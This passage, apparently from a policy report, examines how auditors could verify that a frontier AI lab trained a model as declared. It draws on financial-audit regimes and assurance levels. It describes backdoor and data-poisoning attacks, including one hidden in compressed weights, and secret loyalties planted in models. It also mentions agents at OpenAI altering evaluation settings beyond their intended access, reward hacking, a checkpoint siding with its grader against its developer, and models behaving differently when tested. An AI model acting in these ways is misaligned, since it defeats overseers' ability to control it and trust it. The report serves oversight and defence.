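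Keeping everything from every run is impractical. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the weights, data batches and other details at each training step, but expect major storage problems. For example, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it at 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. The lab therefore has to declare how often it saves checkpoints, and the auditor has to decide whether the gaps between them are small enough.

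The declaration needs separate entries for reward models and other automated graders. The lab would give each grader's fingerprint, written scoring instructions, and training data, and list the runs that used it. The auditor could read the instructions and have the grader score pairs of answers that differ only in whom they favour.

### Intended behaviour, approvals and the final choice

The declaration should identify the version of the model spec that the lab was training towards. Without it, an auditor who finds that a model favours the lab's own products cannot tell whether the lab intended this. If the spec forbids the preference, the auditor has reason to investigate.

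For each dataset, grader, code change and release, the lab would name the people who approved it and the rule that authorized them to do so. Digital signatures can confirm whose keys were used to approve a change, but the auditor would need interviews to learn whether those people had looked at what they signed.

The lab should also list every time it broke its own rules. A large training run takes weeks, during which machines fail and staff make urgent repairs, so a declaration that lists no violations would be a reason for doubt.

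Finally, the lab has to explain how it chose the released checkpoint. It would list the candidates, their test scores, the selection rule and the person who applied it. Otherwise, someone who wanted the model to favour a particular person could train several versions openly and pick the one that happened to do so.

The record must cover everything done to the weights until they reach the servers, including any compression to make the model cheaper to run. Sharif cites research in which attackers hid harmful behaviour that appeared only in the compressed version, with a success rate of 88.7%. Even a perfect record of the original weights would not reveal this attack.

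### Precision, completeness and materiality

Each line of the declaration must be precise enough that a test could show it to be false. "We filter our data" is true even if the filter removes only one example in a million. A checkable version might read: "On 3 March we ran version 5.2 of our filter on dataset A, removed every example that scored above 0.8, and kept 391,796 of 410,000 examples." An auditor can run the same filter on the same dataset and see whether the same examples remain.

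This shows that the filter ran, but not that it works. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples that a sound filter should catch, and an auditor could plant some too. They also want labs to keep their filters secret from attackers, so a lab might give the auditor the full filtering rule and publish only its fingerprint.

Completeness means that nothing outside the declaration affected the weights. It is the hardest property to establish, because an auditor can confirm every line of the declaration and still not know what is missing from it. Linked fingerprints can expose a checkpoint that was altered between two runs, because the file that enters the second run no longer matches the file that left the first. But if someone adds a secret dataset during a declared run, the lab records the fingerprint of the corrupted result, and the chain looks intact. An auditor has to repeat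 or cryptographically prove part of the run to rule that out, and has to account for the lab's computing hardware to find a secret run elsewhere.

The lab should still state that nothing outside the declaration changed the weights. An undeclared dataset would then make a signed statement false, rather than only leaving the declaration incomplete.

Materiality concerns which departures from the declaration matter. In accounting, an error is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Size is a natural guide to materiality there, but a poor one for training data, because a very small amount of data can plant a backdoor. The 250 documents that planted one in Anthropic's experiments held about 287,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a frontier model trained on 100 trillion tokens, of which 287,000 would be about three parts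 in a billion. Even if a filter caught 99.9% of the poisoned text, an attacker would need to plant only 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the data.

A better rule would judge whether a breach is material by the kind of change involved. Any unapproved change to what the model learned from, or to how a grader scored it, should count as material, however small. A machine failure need not count if the run restarted from a checkpoint with the right fingerprint. Missing records should count when they prevent the auditor from telling which kind of change occurred. The lab and the auditor should agree on these rules before the run, because afterwards the lab will be tempted to call every breach minor.

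This rule is strict, and a busy lab could break it often for innocent reasons. The auditor could report the number of breaches and describe only those that nobody could explain. But calling breaches immaterial because they involved few examples would defeat the rule's purpose.

### Declaring before or after training

A lab that writes its declaration after training can describe whatever happened, including any tampering, as the plan. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026), a cybersecurity framework, suggests that labs prevent this by recording fingerprints of their datasets in an append-only log before training starts. People can add entries to such a log but not remove them, so a lab could not quietly replace a dataset and rewrite its history. An outside party should hold a copy, because a lab with the only copy could replace the whole log.

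Much of what a lab must declare does not exist when training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts during the run, and staff choose the final checkpoint only after seeing test results. The lab can declare the tasks, the graders and the rule for choosing the checkpoint in advance, and add fingerprints of the attempts and results as they appear. The finished declaration would contain a plan, a record of what happened, and a list of the differences between the two.

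Changes during a run also need to be recorded and approved. Suppose the loss, a measure of the model's errors, suddenly rises and an engineer wants to lower the learning rate. The lab would add a dated amendment with the training step, the fingerprint of the latest checkpoint, the old and new settings, the reason, and two approvals. The original plan would stay in the log. If the change cannot wait, the engineer could act first and record an exception, with a deadline for the second approval. A new dataset or a different grader is rarely that urgent and should wait for approval.

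An audit opinion can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the AI Assurance Levels, recommends that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. An opinion on one checkpoint should therefore stop applying to the deployed product when the lab trains the model further.

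### What existing formats cover

Labs already publish model cards and system cards, which describe a model's uses, test results and some of its training. EU law also requires some documentation. In July 2026 NIST published draft templates for such documents in Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. The basic model template requires only information that identifies the model. Its training field is optional, so a lab could conform without describing its training, though more demanding versions of the template can make further fields compulsory.

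An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components. SPDX, one of the main formats, has separate fields for settings and data preparation, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). But SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field is free text, so a precise account and "we trained the model responsibly" would both be valid. The conformance rules in SPDX's *Dataset* profile require exactly one declared licence for each dataset, which is more useful for checking copyright than for finding poisoned data.

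Software can fill in such a list without making it informative. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 lists that software had generated for models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The lists had a valid structure but were only moderately complete, and the information from model cards was the weakest part. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites a related finding that 99.18% of the fields missing from one set of generated lists were either absent from the model card or in a section the software did not use. Frontier labs may keep much better records internally, but a list built from a public card cannot contain more than the card does. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes adding cryptographic links to the datasets and to each change made to them, which an auditor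 could test.

Software engineers have stricter formats for recording how they built a program. One is SLSA, an industry specification whose rules are meant to make a program's list of components credible. An SLSA record names the system that built the program, the instructions it received, the other files it used and the result. At Build Level 3, the highest, the record of outside instructions must be complete, but the list of other files is only "best effort". Training datasets would usually count as other files, so the weaker rule would apply to the input that an attacker is most likely to poison. SLSA also assumes that the build system can be trusted and does not address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software, so it is better suited to protecting a lab from a rogue engineer than to protecting customers from the lab's own leaders.

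The closest match to a declared process is in-toto, a system for securing each step of software production (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, *in-toto*, 2019). The project's owner first signs a layout, which lists the steps and who may perform each one. Each person or machine then signs a record of the files that went in and came out. The user's software compares the records with the layout and rejects the product if a step is missing, the wrong party did it, or a file changed between steps. Torres-Arias and colleagues estimate that their three deployments could address between 83% and 100% of the historical attacks they considered. The weakness for a frontier lab is that everyone has to trust the project's owner. If the owner includes a corrupt step in the layout, the records will still match, so an outside auditor would have to review the layout as well as the records.

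Other formats start from the files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Such a signature lets users check who published a file and whether it has changed since, but not how the model was trained. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* takes a system for detecting altered photos and videos and adapts it to models and datasets.

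Atlas, a prototype from Intel researchers, combines several of these ideas. Each step produces a signed record with fingerprints of the step's inputs, its outputs and the earlier records, and the training code runs in hardware that shields it from outside interference. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests, but those tests covered the fine-tuning of small models. Spoczynski and colleagues also acknowledge that Atlas still had limited support for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training.

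Tan and colleagues cover more of the training process but report no results yet. Sharif's proposal links the training data to the weights, the deployed model and each answer, but has no fields for training code or settings. Neither proposal covers graders, abandoned runs or the choice of checkpoint. Sharif's sample record also includes the claim that a screening for poisoned data flagged no documents. The signature would prove who made that claim, but an auditor would have to repeat the screening to check it.

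### An invented declaration

The following example declaration covers one post-training run at an imaginary lab, and its fingerprints are shortened. "Confirm" means an auditor with access to the lab's files could check the whole line, "sample" means the auditor could check only some cases, and "trust" means the auditor would have to rely on the lab's word.

| The lab's statement | What an auditor could do |
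|---|---|
| We started from checkpoint P-31 (fingerprint 7c1e…), the final output of our pretraining run. | **Confirm** that the files match. **Trust** that pretraining was clean, unless another audit covered it. |
| Dataset A has 410,000 examples that a named supplier's staff wrote. | **Confirm** the count and fingerprint. **Sample** the content. **Trust** the supplier about who wrote it. |
| Dataset B has 1.2 million examples that our model N-3 wrote. Dataset C has 60,000 tasks for reinforcement learning. | **Confirm** the counts and fingerprints. **Sample** the content and the generation logs. |
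| Filter 5.2 removed 18,204 examples from dataset A. | **Confirm** by running the filter again. |
| We used code version 9f3a… with the attached settings. | **Confirm** that two people approved this version. **Sample** the job records to see whether it was the version that ran. |
| Grader G-7 scored all answers under instructions that favour no person or company. | **Confirm** the wording of the instructions. **Sample** the scores. |
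| We abandoned run 1 after a hardware fault, completed run 2, and repeated it as run 3 with a new random seed. | **Confirm** against the job records. **Sample** the evidence for the fault. |
| At step 3,400 of run 2, an engineer lowered the learning rate three hours before the second approval arrived. | **Confirm** the times and signatures. |
| We released step 6,000 of run 2 because it scored highest on the tests we had named in advance. | **Confirm** the ranking from the recorded scores. **Sample** the tests by repeating some. |
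| The model should follow version 14 of our model spec. | **Confirm** the version. **Sample** the model's behaviour. |
| No other data, code or run changed these weights. | **Trust**, unless the auditor can re-run the training and account for the lab's hardware. |
| Nobody asked staff to make the model favour any person or organisation. | **Trust**, after interviews. |

The last two lines matter most for a secret loyalty and are the hardest for an auditor to check. Accountants call such lines written representations, which are formal statements by the audited company that the auditor accepts without direct proof. The other lines still make lying harder, because an executive who hid a dataset would have to keep it out of the job records, the approvals and the fingerprints, and persuade the people who maintain them to stay quiet.

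Most checks marked "confirm" also depend on the records being genuine, so they fail if one person can edit both the job records and the approvals.

### A faithful process can still be a bad one

Even with the strict record-keeping described above, a lab could follow its declaration exactly and still produce a dangerous model, as OpenAI's accidental reward for cheating suggests. The model would then pass the audit, and customers might trust it more than if it had not been audited.

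This objection is right about the opinion's scope, so the auditor should state plainly that the opinion covers how the lab made the model, not whether the model is safe. But a detailed declaration makes a bad process easier to criticise. It can show an outside expert that nobody tested a grader for bias, or that one executive can approve both a dataset and its release, whereas "we use high-quality graders" gives the expert nothing specific to object to. Fixing the model spec in advance also gives testers a standard to judge the finished model against.

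If labs choose their own rules, the easiest way to pass an audit is to promise very little, so someone other than the lab should set the minimum contents of the declaration. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and also to judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice, using criteria the auditors can define themselves. An auditor could then report that a lab had followed its declared process but that the process was inadequate.

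## Sarbanes-Oxley and SOC 2 as a template for testing a lab's controls

Even with a full declaration, an auditor can't inspect every dataset, code change and run behind a frontier model. Financial auditors have the same problem with large companies, which may record millions of transactions a year. They address it partly by testing internal controls, a company's procedures meant to prevent or detect errors or unauthorised acts. If the procedure for approving payments works reliably, the auditor can examine fewer payments.

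Two American regimes have made testing a company's controls routine. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to report on their controls over financial reporting. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls over its information systems, mainly for the provider's customers. Auditors could borrow methods from both regimes, though neither was designed for AI training.

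### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron and other accounting scandals. Section 302, codified in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in every annual and quarterly report that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They also accept responsibility for the internal controls and confirm that they evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days. They must have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, involving management or employees with a significant role in the controls.

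A lab could copy Sarbanes-Oxley by having its chief executive and head of research sign its declared training process. They would then be personally stating that nobody asked staff to make the model favour any person, and they are the people best placed to give such an order. Their signatures wouldn't prove that the model was free of tampering.

Section 404 requires management to assess the company's financial controls at the end of each year. Under section 404(b), the accounting firm that audits the company's accounts must also attest to that assessment, though the U.S. Code exempts smaller companies and "emerging growth" companies from the attestation. A rule adopted by the SEC (2003), the US securities regulator, requires the company to include the auditor's report in its annual report, so anyone can read the auditor's opinion.

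The Act also forbids officers and directors from fraudulently misleading, coercing or manipulating an auditor. That ban applies only to audits of financial statements, so it would not cover an executive who lied to an auditor about a training run.

### How auditors choose and test controls

Auditors who do this work follow *AS 2201*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards for US listed companies. The standard prescribes a top-down approach. The auditor starts with the financial statements as a whole and with company-wide controls, such as oversight by the board of directors, then works down to the accounts where a serious misstatement is reasonably possible. For each of these accounts, the auditor asks what could go wrong and tests the controls that address those risks. The auditor doesn't need to test every control, or to test two that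 do the same job.

For a lab, the auditor would start with the released model and ask how something unauthorised could have shaped its weights. The auditor would focus most on post-training data and graders. The auditor could then do a walkthrough, following one item through the whole process with the same documents and software the staff use. For example, the auditor might follow one dataset from the supplier's delivery, through filtering and approval, to the checkpoint it helped to produce.

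AS 2201 distinguishes two ways a control can fail. A control has a faulty design if it would not prevent or detect the problem even if people followed it exactly. For example, a rule that two people must approve every dataset gives little protection if both report to the executive who wants the dataset in. A control fails in operation if its design is sound but people don't follow it, as when engineers skip the second approval at weekends, or if they lack the authority or competence to carry it out.

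The PCAOB ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they usually produce, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own to conclude that a control works. At a lab, performing a control again could mean recomputing a checkpoint's fingerprint or rerunning a data filter.

The most serious finding is a material weakness, which the PCAOB defines as a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement. A material weakness can exist even if no misstatement has occurred. One is enough for an adverse opinion, but an occasional deviation doesn't necessarily make a control ineffective.

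An auditor applying this standard to training could fail a lab without finding any tampering. If one executive can both add a dataset and approve the model's release, that is a material weakness even if nobody has ever abused it, because the standard doesn't let an auditor infer from the absence of errors that a control works.

Section 404 fits training badly in one respect, because the auditor's opinion describes the controls on a single date, the end of the company's financial year. A company can repair a faulty control in the autumn and still get a clean opinion, provided the new control has run long enough for the auditor to test it. But a loyalty that someone planted in a model in March, before the repair, would still be in the weights in December. An opinion on training therefore has to cover the whole period from the first data to the released checkpoint.

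### SOC 2 and processing integrity

A SOC 2 report can cover a period of time. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the SOC 2 criteria in *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) explains that a 2022 revision updated the guidance but left the criteria unchanged.

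Of the five categories in the title, processing integrity comes closest to training-process integrity. It requires processing to be "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA's explanation adds that systems should work free from unauthorised manipulation. Five criteria set out what this involves. The company has to:

- define what the processing should produce
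- control what goes in
- control the processing itself
- deliver the output completely and accurately
- store inputs, unfinished work and outputs properly

With datasets as the inputs and checkpoints as the outputs, this is already the outline of a training audit.

Other criteria apply to every category. The company should give people only the access their jobs need and divide sensitive tasks between them. It should authorise, test and approve changes to data and software, and monitor its systems for anomalies. The AICPA's guidance suggests looking for unauthorised actions by authorised staff, which would include those of a rogue engineer.

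SOC for Supply Chain, a less familiar examination for companies that make or distribute goods, uses the same criteria as SOC 2. In this examination, processing integrity means that production yields goods that meet their specifications. It may suit a lab better than SOC 2, because a lab makes a model before offering it as a service. However, a model spec is much looser than the specification for a machine part.

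SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on management's description of its system and on the design of the controls. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a stated period, and describes the tests and their results. Customers could learn from a Type 1 report on training that the lab had sensible rules, but they would need a Type 2 report to learn whether staff followed them while the model was in training.

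The auditor judges management's description against separate criteria (US Department of Labor, 2022). A lab's declared training process could serve as that description.

Section 404 audits and SOC 2 examinations both aim for reasonable assurance, which means high confidence but not certainty. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as "the controls were effective". In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, relying mainly on questions and analysis, and concludes only that it found no sign of a problem. Limited assurance is cheaper and could be a useful first step for a lab that has never been audited. But it is a poor defence against a secret loyalty, because an executive can easily influence what staff tell an interviewer.

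### Testing the controls on training

The table applies these methods to five controls that a lab might declare.

| Control | Test | Evidence | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dataset approval.** Two authorised people approve each dataset before any run uses it. | Pick files from a run's input records and trace each one back to its approvals. Rerun the filter on some of them. | Signed approvals, file fingerprints, filter results, interviews with the approvers | A run used an unapproved file, a file changed after approval, or one person controlled both approvals. |
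| **Code review.** Someone other than the author reviews every change to training or grading code. | Use software to match every change to a review. On a test copy, try to add a change without one. | Commit history, reviewers' comments, repository settings | An author approved their own change, or an administrator could skip the review without setting off an alert. |
| **Run launch.** The cluster starts a run only if its code, data and settings match an approved plan. | Try to launch a small test run with one altered setting. Trace real runs back to their plans. | Job records, fingerprints of the settings, the system's refusal | The altered run starts, or a real run has no approved plan. |
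| **Checkpoint promotion.** Staff release only the checkpoint that the declared rule selected, after an independent team signs off. | Recompute the fingerprint of the model on the servers and trace it back to a run. Reapply the selection rule. | Signed checkpoint records, test scores, sign-offs | The fingerprints differ, the rule points to another checkpoint, or the training team signed off its own work. |
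| **Log protection.** Nobody who runs training can change or delete its logs. | Try to edit a log from an engineer's account and from an administrator's. Compare the log with a copy held outside the lab. | Account permissions, alerts, the outside copy | An edit succeeds, the copies differ, or the log has a gap that nobody can explain. |

An auditor has to start from the datasets that entered the training run and trace each one back to its approval. Starting from the approvals would only confirm that the approved datasets exist, and would miss any dataset used without approval.

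A missing approval is less serious if another control can make up for it, such as an independent team checking every file against the approved list just before training starts. The PCAOB accepts such compensating controls only if they are precise enough to catch a material error, so a monthly meeting at which managers discuss data quality would not qualify.

An auditor should test log protection early, because most of the evidence in the table comes from logs and signed records, and a failure there affects all the other rows.

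### What a sample can find

Auditors usually test a sample of items, and they can calculate how large it needs to be. Suppose staff skip the required approval for a fraction *p* of datasets. If the auditor picks *n* datasets at random from a long list, the chance that all of them have approvals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 5% and *n* = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%, and it is lower for higher values of *p*. An auditor who finds no missing approvals in 59 datasets can therefore say with 95% confidence that staff skip approval for less than 5% of datasets.

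A stricter claim needs a larger sample. It takes 299 items without a failure to support a failure rate below 1%. Allowing for a single failure also increases the sample size, so to support the original 5% claim, the auditor would have to plan to test 93 items and find no more than one failure.

These sample sizes suit a control that fails occasionally because people are busy or careless, but they are nearly useless for detecting a single deliberate act. Suppose a lab made 500 training runs in a year and somebody tampered with one of them. A random sample of 25 runs would have a 5% chance of including it, and a sample of 59 would have about a 12% chance. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to examine 475 runs. Even a sample of 59 with no bad runs would still be consistent with more than twenty bad runs among the 500.

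The auditor must also recognise the tampering when the sample includes the affected run. If they would notice it only half the time, the chance of catching it with a sample of 25 runs falls to 2.5%. Detection is more likely if the act leaves traces in several places. An auditor who independently samples 5% of the records for each of the five controls in the table has about a 23% chance of drawing at least one of five traces, though a careful attacker would try to leave fewer.

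Most of a lab's records are digital, which gives it an advantage over traditional accounting departments. Software can compare every file in every run with the list of approvals, so the auditor need not sample for that test. People can then examine the mismatches and the riskiest runs. For fraud, the PCAOB similarly directs auditors to controls over late or unusual entries in the accounts. The equivalents at a lab would be data added shortly before a release, runs that an executive requested, and changes that staff made under an emergency exception.

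Auditors should vary their tests from year to year so the company can't predict them. A lab that knows the auditor always checks the final post-training run could put poisoned data in an earlier one.

Even a complete check of a lab's controls can miss tampering, because a tampered run with every required signature will pass a test for signatures. Financial auditors face the same problem, so AS 2201 requires them to examine the accounts directly, however good the controls look, for example by checking recorded amounts against outside evidence. An audit of training also needs to examine the data, the model and parts of the run directly. Testing controls can show that a lab's routine is dependable, which makes an unexplained exception stand out, but it can't show that nobody ever departed from the routine.

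### Weak points in the analogy

Financial auditors work with accounting rules developed over many decades. They must also judge a company's controls against a suitable, recognised framework. AI training has no accepted equivalent, so no standard defines how many people should approve a dataset, how long a lab should keep its checkpoints, or how to test a grader for favouritism.

SOC 2 doesn't fill this gap, because it measures controls against the company's own objectives. According to the AICPA, these come mainly from management's commitments to customers in contracts and public statements. If a lab has promised its customers nothing about training, the auditor has almost nothing to test. Brundage and colleagues also worry that frontier AI audits could become a checkbox exercise or fall behind changes in the industry. A fixed list of controls would carry this risk, since labs' training methods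 change faster than standards bodies usually work.

Management override is a more serious problem for anyone worried about secret loyalties. AS 2201 defines internal control over financial reporting as a process designed by, or under the supervision of, the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The PCAOB acknowledges that managers can override controls and that employees can collude to get around them. The standard reduces this risk, but does not remove it, by requiring auditors to consider whether top management behaves with integrity and whether the audit committee exercises real oversight. Auditors must also treat any fraud by senior management, whatever the amount, as a sign of a material weakness. They may not use the work of people who lack objectivity, however competent.

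A lab could have the people who approve datasets report to a board committee for that part of their job, so that the chief executive couldn't dismiss them for refusing to approve one. The committee adds little if the board is loyal to the chief executive, or if the chief executive controls it through voting shares. The lab's systems could also notify the auditor automatically whenever an executive used special access or suspended a rule. This works even if everyone inside the lab stays silent, but only if the executive doesn't control the people who maintain the notification system.

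AI agents also weaken the analogy. Much of internal control relies on dividing a task between people, because two people are less likely to make the same mistake or agree on a fraud than one person is to err or cheat alone. Two agents running on the same model share the same weaknesses, and perhaps the same hidden loyalty, so an auditor should not count one's approval of the other's change as independent. Agents may also use access that nobody meant to give them, as the agents at OpenAI did when they changed evaluation settings in July 2026. A lab would have to list its agents' credentials along with those of its staff, and an auditor would have to test what each agent could do as well as what its instructions permitted.

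AS 2201 lets an auditor assume that an automated control still works if it has not changed since the last test and the general controls over the software are sound. This assumption is much less sensible for an agent that reviews code than for a program that adds up invoices, because the agent may treat two similar code changes differently, and its behaviour may shift whenever the lab updates the underlying model. An auditor should retest such an agent after every update and include some planted code changes that it ought to reject.

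### What section 404 has achieved, and what it costs

It is hard to measure whether auditors' attestations have improved financial reporting, partly because the companies that need one are larger than those that don't and differ from them in other ways. The SEC now wants to narrow the requirement, which makes its view of the benefits useful evidence. In its proposed rule, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), the SEC accepts that attestation makes management's statements about its controls more reliable. It adds that the process may reveal a material weakness that management had missed or played down.

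The costs are easier to see. In 2019, some companies told the SEC that attestation was the most expensive part of being classed among the larger companies that need it. The Government Accountability Office, which carries out studies for Congress, found that section 404 burdens smaller companies more in proportion to their size. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that accounting firms stand to lose more than $400 million in fees if the rule change goes through. That figure excludes the fees that would continue and the time companies' own staff spend on the work. Frontier labs are large, so the burden would be proportionally lighter for them, but they would also be paying for tests that nobody has standardised yet.

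Wells Fargo's clean audit opinion gave the public little protection. In September 2016, US authorities fined the bank $185 million because its employees had opened roughly two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. The accounting firm KPMG had approved the bank's financial controls throughout those years. Critics saw this as an audit failure, but KPMG argued that the sums were too small to affect the bank's accounts significantly and that no key control over financial reporting was involved. Even if KPMG was right, the case shows that size can be a poor guide to materiality, since unauthorised acts that mattered a great deal to customers hardly showed up in the bank's books.

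The rule change would also reduce the number of companies that need an attestation, limiting the requirement to those in the toughest reporting category. That category now starts at $700 million of public float, meaning shares that outside investors hold. The proposal would raise the threshold to $2 billion and require 60 months of reporting before a company could enter the category (EY, 2026). The agency estimates that about 81% of listed companies filing on domestic forms would fall outside it, according to the National Law Review, though they account for only 6.5% of public float. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that Congress intended such relief to be temporary and for new companies, and that the proposal would make it the default.

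Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, classifies the company as a "non-accelerated filer", which doesn't need an auditor's attestation. Under current rules, a large company can leave that category after a year of reporting and one annual report. Under the SEC's proposal, every newly listed company, whatever its size, would stay there for its first five years, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings*. A separate proposal from the New York Stock Exchange would give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department. Cohn (2026), in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, reports that the internal auditors' professional body opposes it. If regulators approved both proposals, a lab listed on that exchange could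 spend its first five years as a public company with neither check, and any later attestation would cover its accounts and not its training.

### What the labs' existing certificates cover

The law fixes the subject of a section 404 audit, so the company cannot negotiate it. If management restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. SOC 2 gives the company far more freedom. Management decides which system the report describes and may choose one or more of the five categories. A company can therefore have a flawless SOC 2 report that leaves out processing integrity.

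Anthropic and OpenAI both offer customers SOC 2 reports, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI. Neither has to cover training. A SOC 2 report is based on the lab's commitments to its customers, which typically concern the security of their data and the availability of the service. The lab also defines the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A lab could therefore hold both documents without anyone having traced a single post-training dataset to its approval.

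Outsiders will have trouble finding out what a SOC 2 report covers. Accountants restrict these reports to customers and other readers who know enough to interpret them, and companies usually ask for a confidentiality agreement before sharing one. A SOC 3 report, the version for general readers, contains the auditor's opinion but omits the detailed tests and results. A customer who gets the full SOC 2 report should check whether the system description includes the training cluster and the data pipeline, whether the audit covered processing integrity, and whether the report's period covers when the lab trained the model.

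Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside an assessment's scope. Her warning is about the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for outside assessments of AI developers but doesn't define who is qualified to do them. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the warning also applies to her own industry's products. Newer products don't necessarily close the gap in scope. Desai describes one that pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certificate based on technical tests of AI agents, which also concerns the finished system rather than how it was trained.

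A large customer, such as a government department, could use its contract to bring training into the scope of a SOC 2 audit. SOC 2 auditors test whether a company's controls meet its commitments, so the contract could commit the lab to following the declared process and require a Type 2 report on processing integrity that covers the training cluster. If the lab refused, it would at least be clear that its existing certificate did not cover training.

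## How much access each level of assurance needs

Even when a contract brings training into an audit's scope, the auditor's opinion is worth little if the lab chooses what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues therefore built their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) largely around access. The audits they propose would cover a lab's safety and security as a whole, including how it uses models internally and protects them from theft. But the levels also give a rough guide to what an auditor must see before confirming that a lab trained a model as it declared.

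### From questioning the model to opening the records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model. White-box access to the model's weights and internal activity lets them run stronger attacks on the model and retrain it. What the paper calls "outside-the-box" access covers the lab's code, data, documentation and internal test results. This access matters most for checking the integrity of the training process, because weights contain no record of who approved a dataset.

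*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum auditors need and leaves open when they need more. It argues that queries produce concrete evidence about the audited system, work on any type of model and carry less risk than deeper access. It also argues that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee fails if a lab answers the queries with a different model, or if the model detects the test and behaves differently.

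Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) extends the case for deeper access to the training run itself. Apollo tests models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. It wants outsiders to:

- test checkpoints from the middle of a run
- inspect the training examples, the reinforcement learning tasks, the graders and the model's recorded attempts
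- review the lab's decisions during the run, such as adding a dataset or restarting from an earlier checkpoint

Apollo reasons that a bad tendency may appear midway through post-training and no longer be visible by the end. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Apollo tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with its grader against the developer 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This partly supports Apollo's reasoning, since it shows that checkpoints can differ, but here the tendency grew instead of disappearing.

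The review of decisions comes closest to checking a declared process, and Apollo thinks it would expose fewer secrets than inspecting data. However, it relies on a record that the developer writes. The review may still work for bad goals that arise by accident, which are Apollo's main concern, but an executive who planted a loyalty in a model would leave that decision out of the record. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in labs accepting them.

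### The four levels, applied to training

Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees of training | Estimated cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Written representations, and several checkpoints through an API | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, subsets of training data, records of how the lab allocated its computing power | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
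| AAL-3, high | Several years | All training data, the internals of every model, detailed logs with cryptographic provenance | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation (signed reports from chips about the software they run), surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

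Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain about the costs, and their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Money is probably not the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the lab and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year each, far more than the estimated cost of even an AAL-4 audit.

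At AAL-1, the lab describes its training in a written representation, which the auditor takes largely at face value. The auditor can spot a glaring contradiction between the lab's policies and its documents, but cannot detect undisclosed training runs, deliberate concealment, or differences between the documents and what staff did.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they check that the model they audited is the one the lab has deployed. They can find negligence, cherry-picked test results and places where practice departs from policy, but only in the areas they examine. They will probably miss hidden runs, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud.

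At AAL-3, auditors can examine any system or decision and review training runs as they happen. This should expose most concealment and any major undisclosed run, provided all of the lab's computing use is accounted for. The auditors must still assume that the monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Several parties working together, or someone who had corrupted the monitoring system, could deceive them.

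AAL-4 auditors assume the lab will cheat if it can. Several teams work independently, destroy sample chips to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They should detect even fairly small hidden runs, though not an evasion technique nobody has thought of. Brundage and colleagues intended AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

### Records an outsider could ask for

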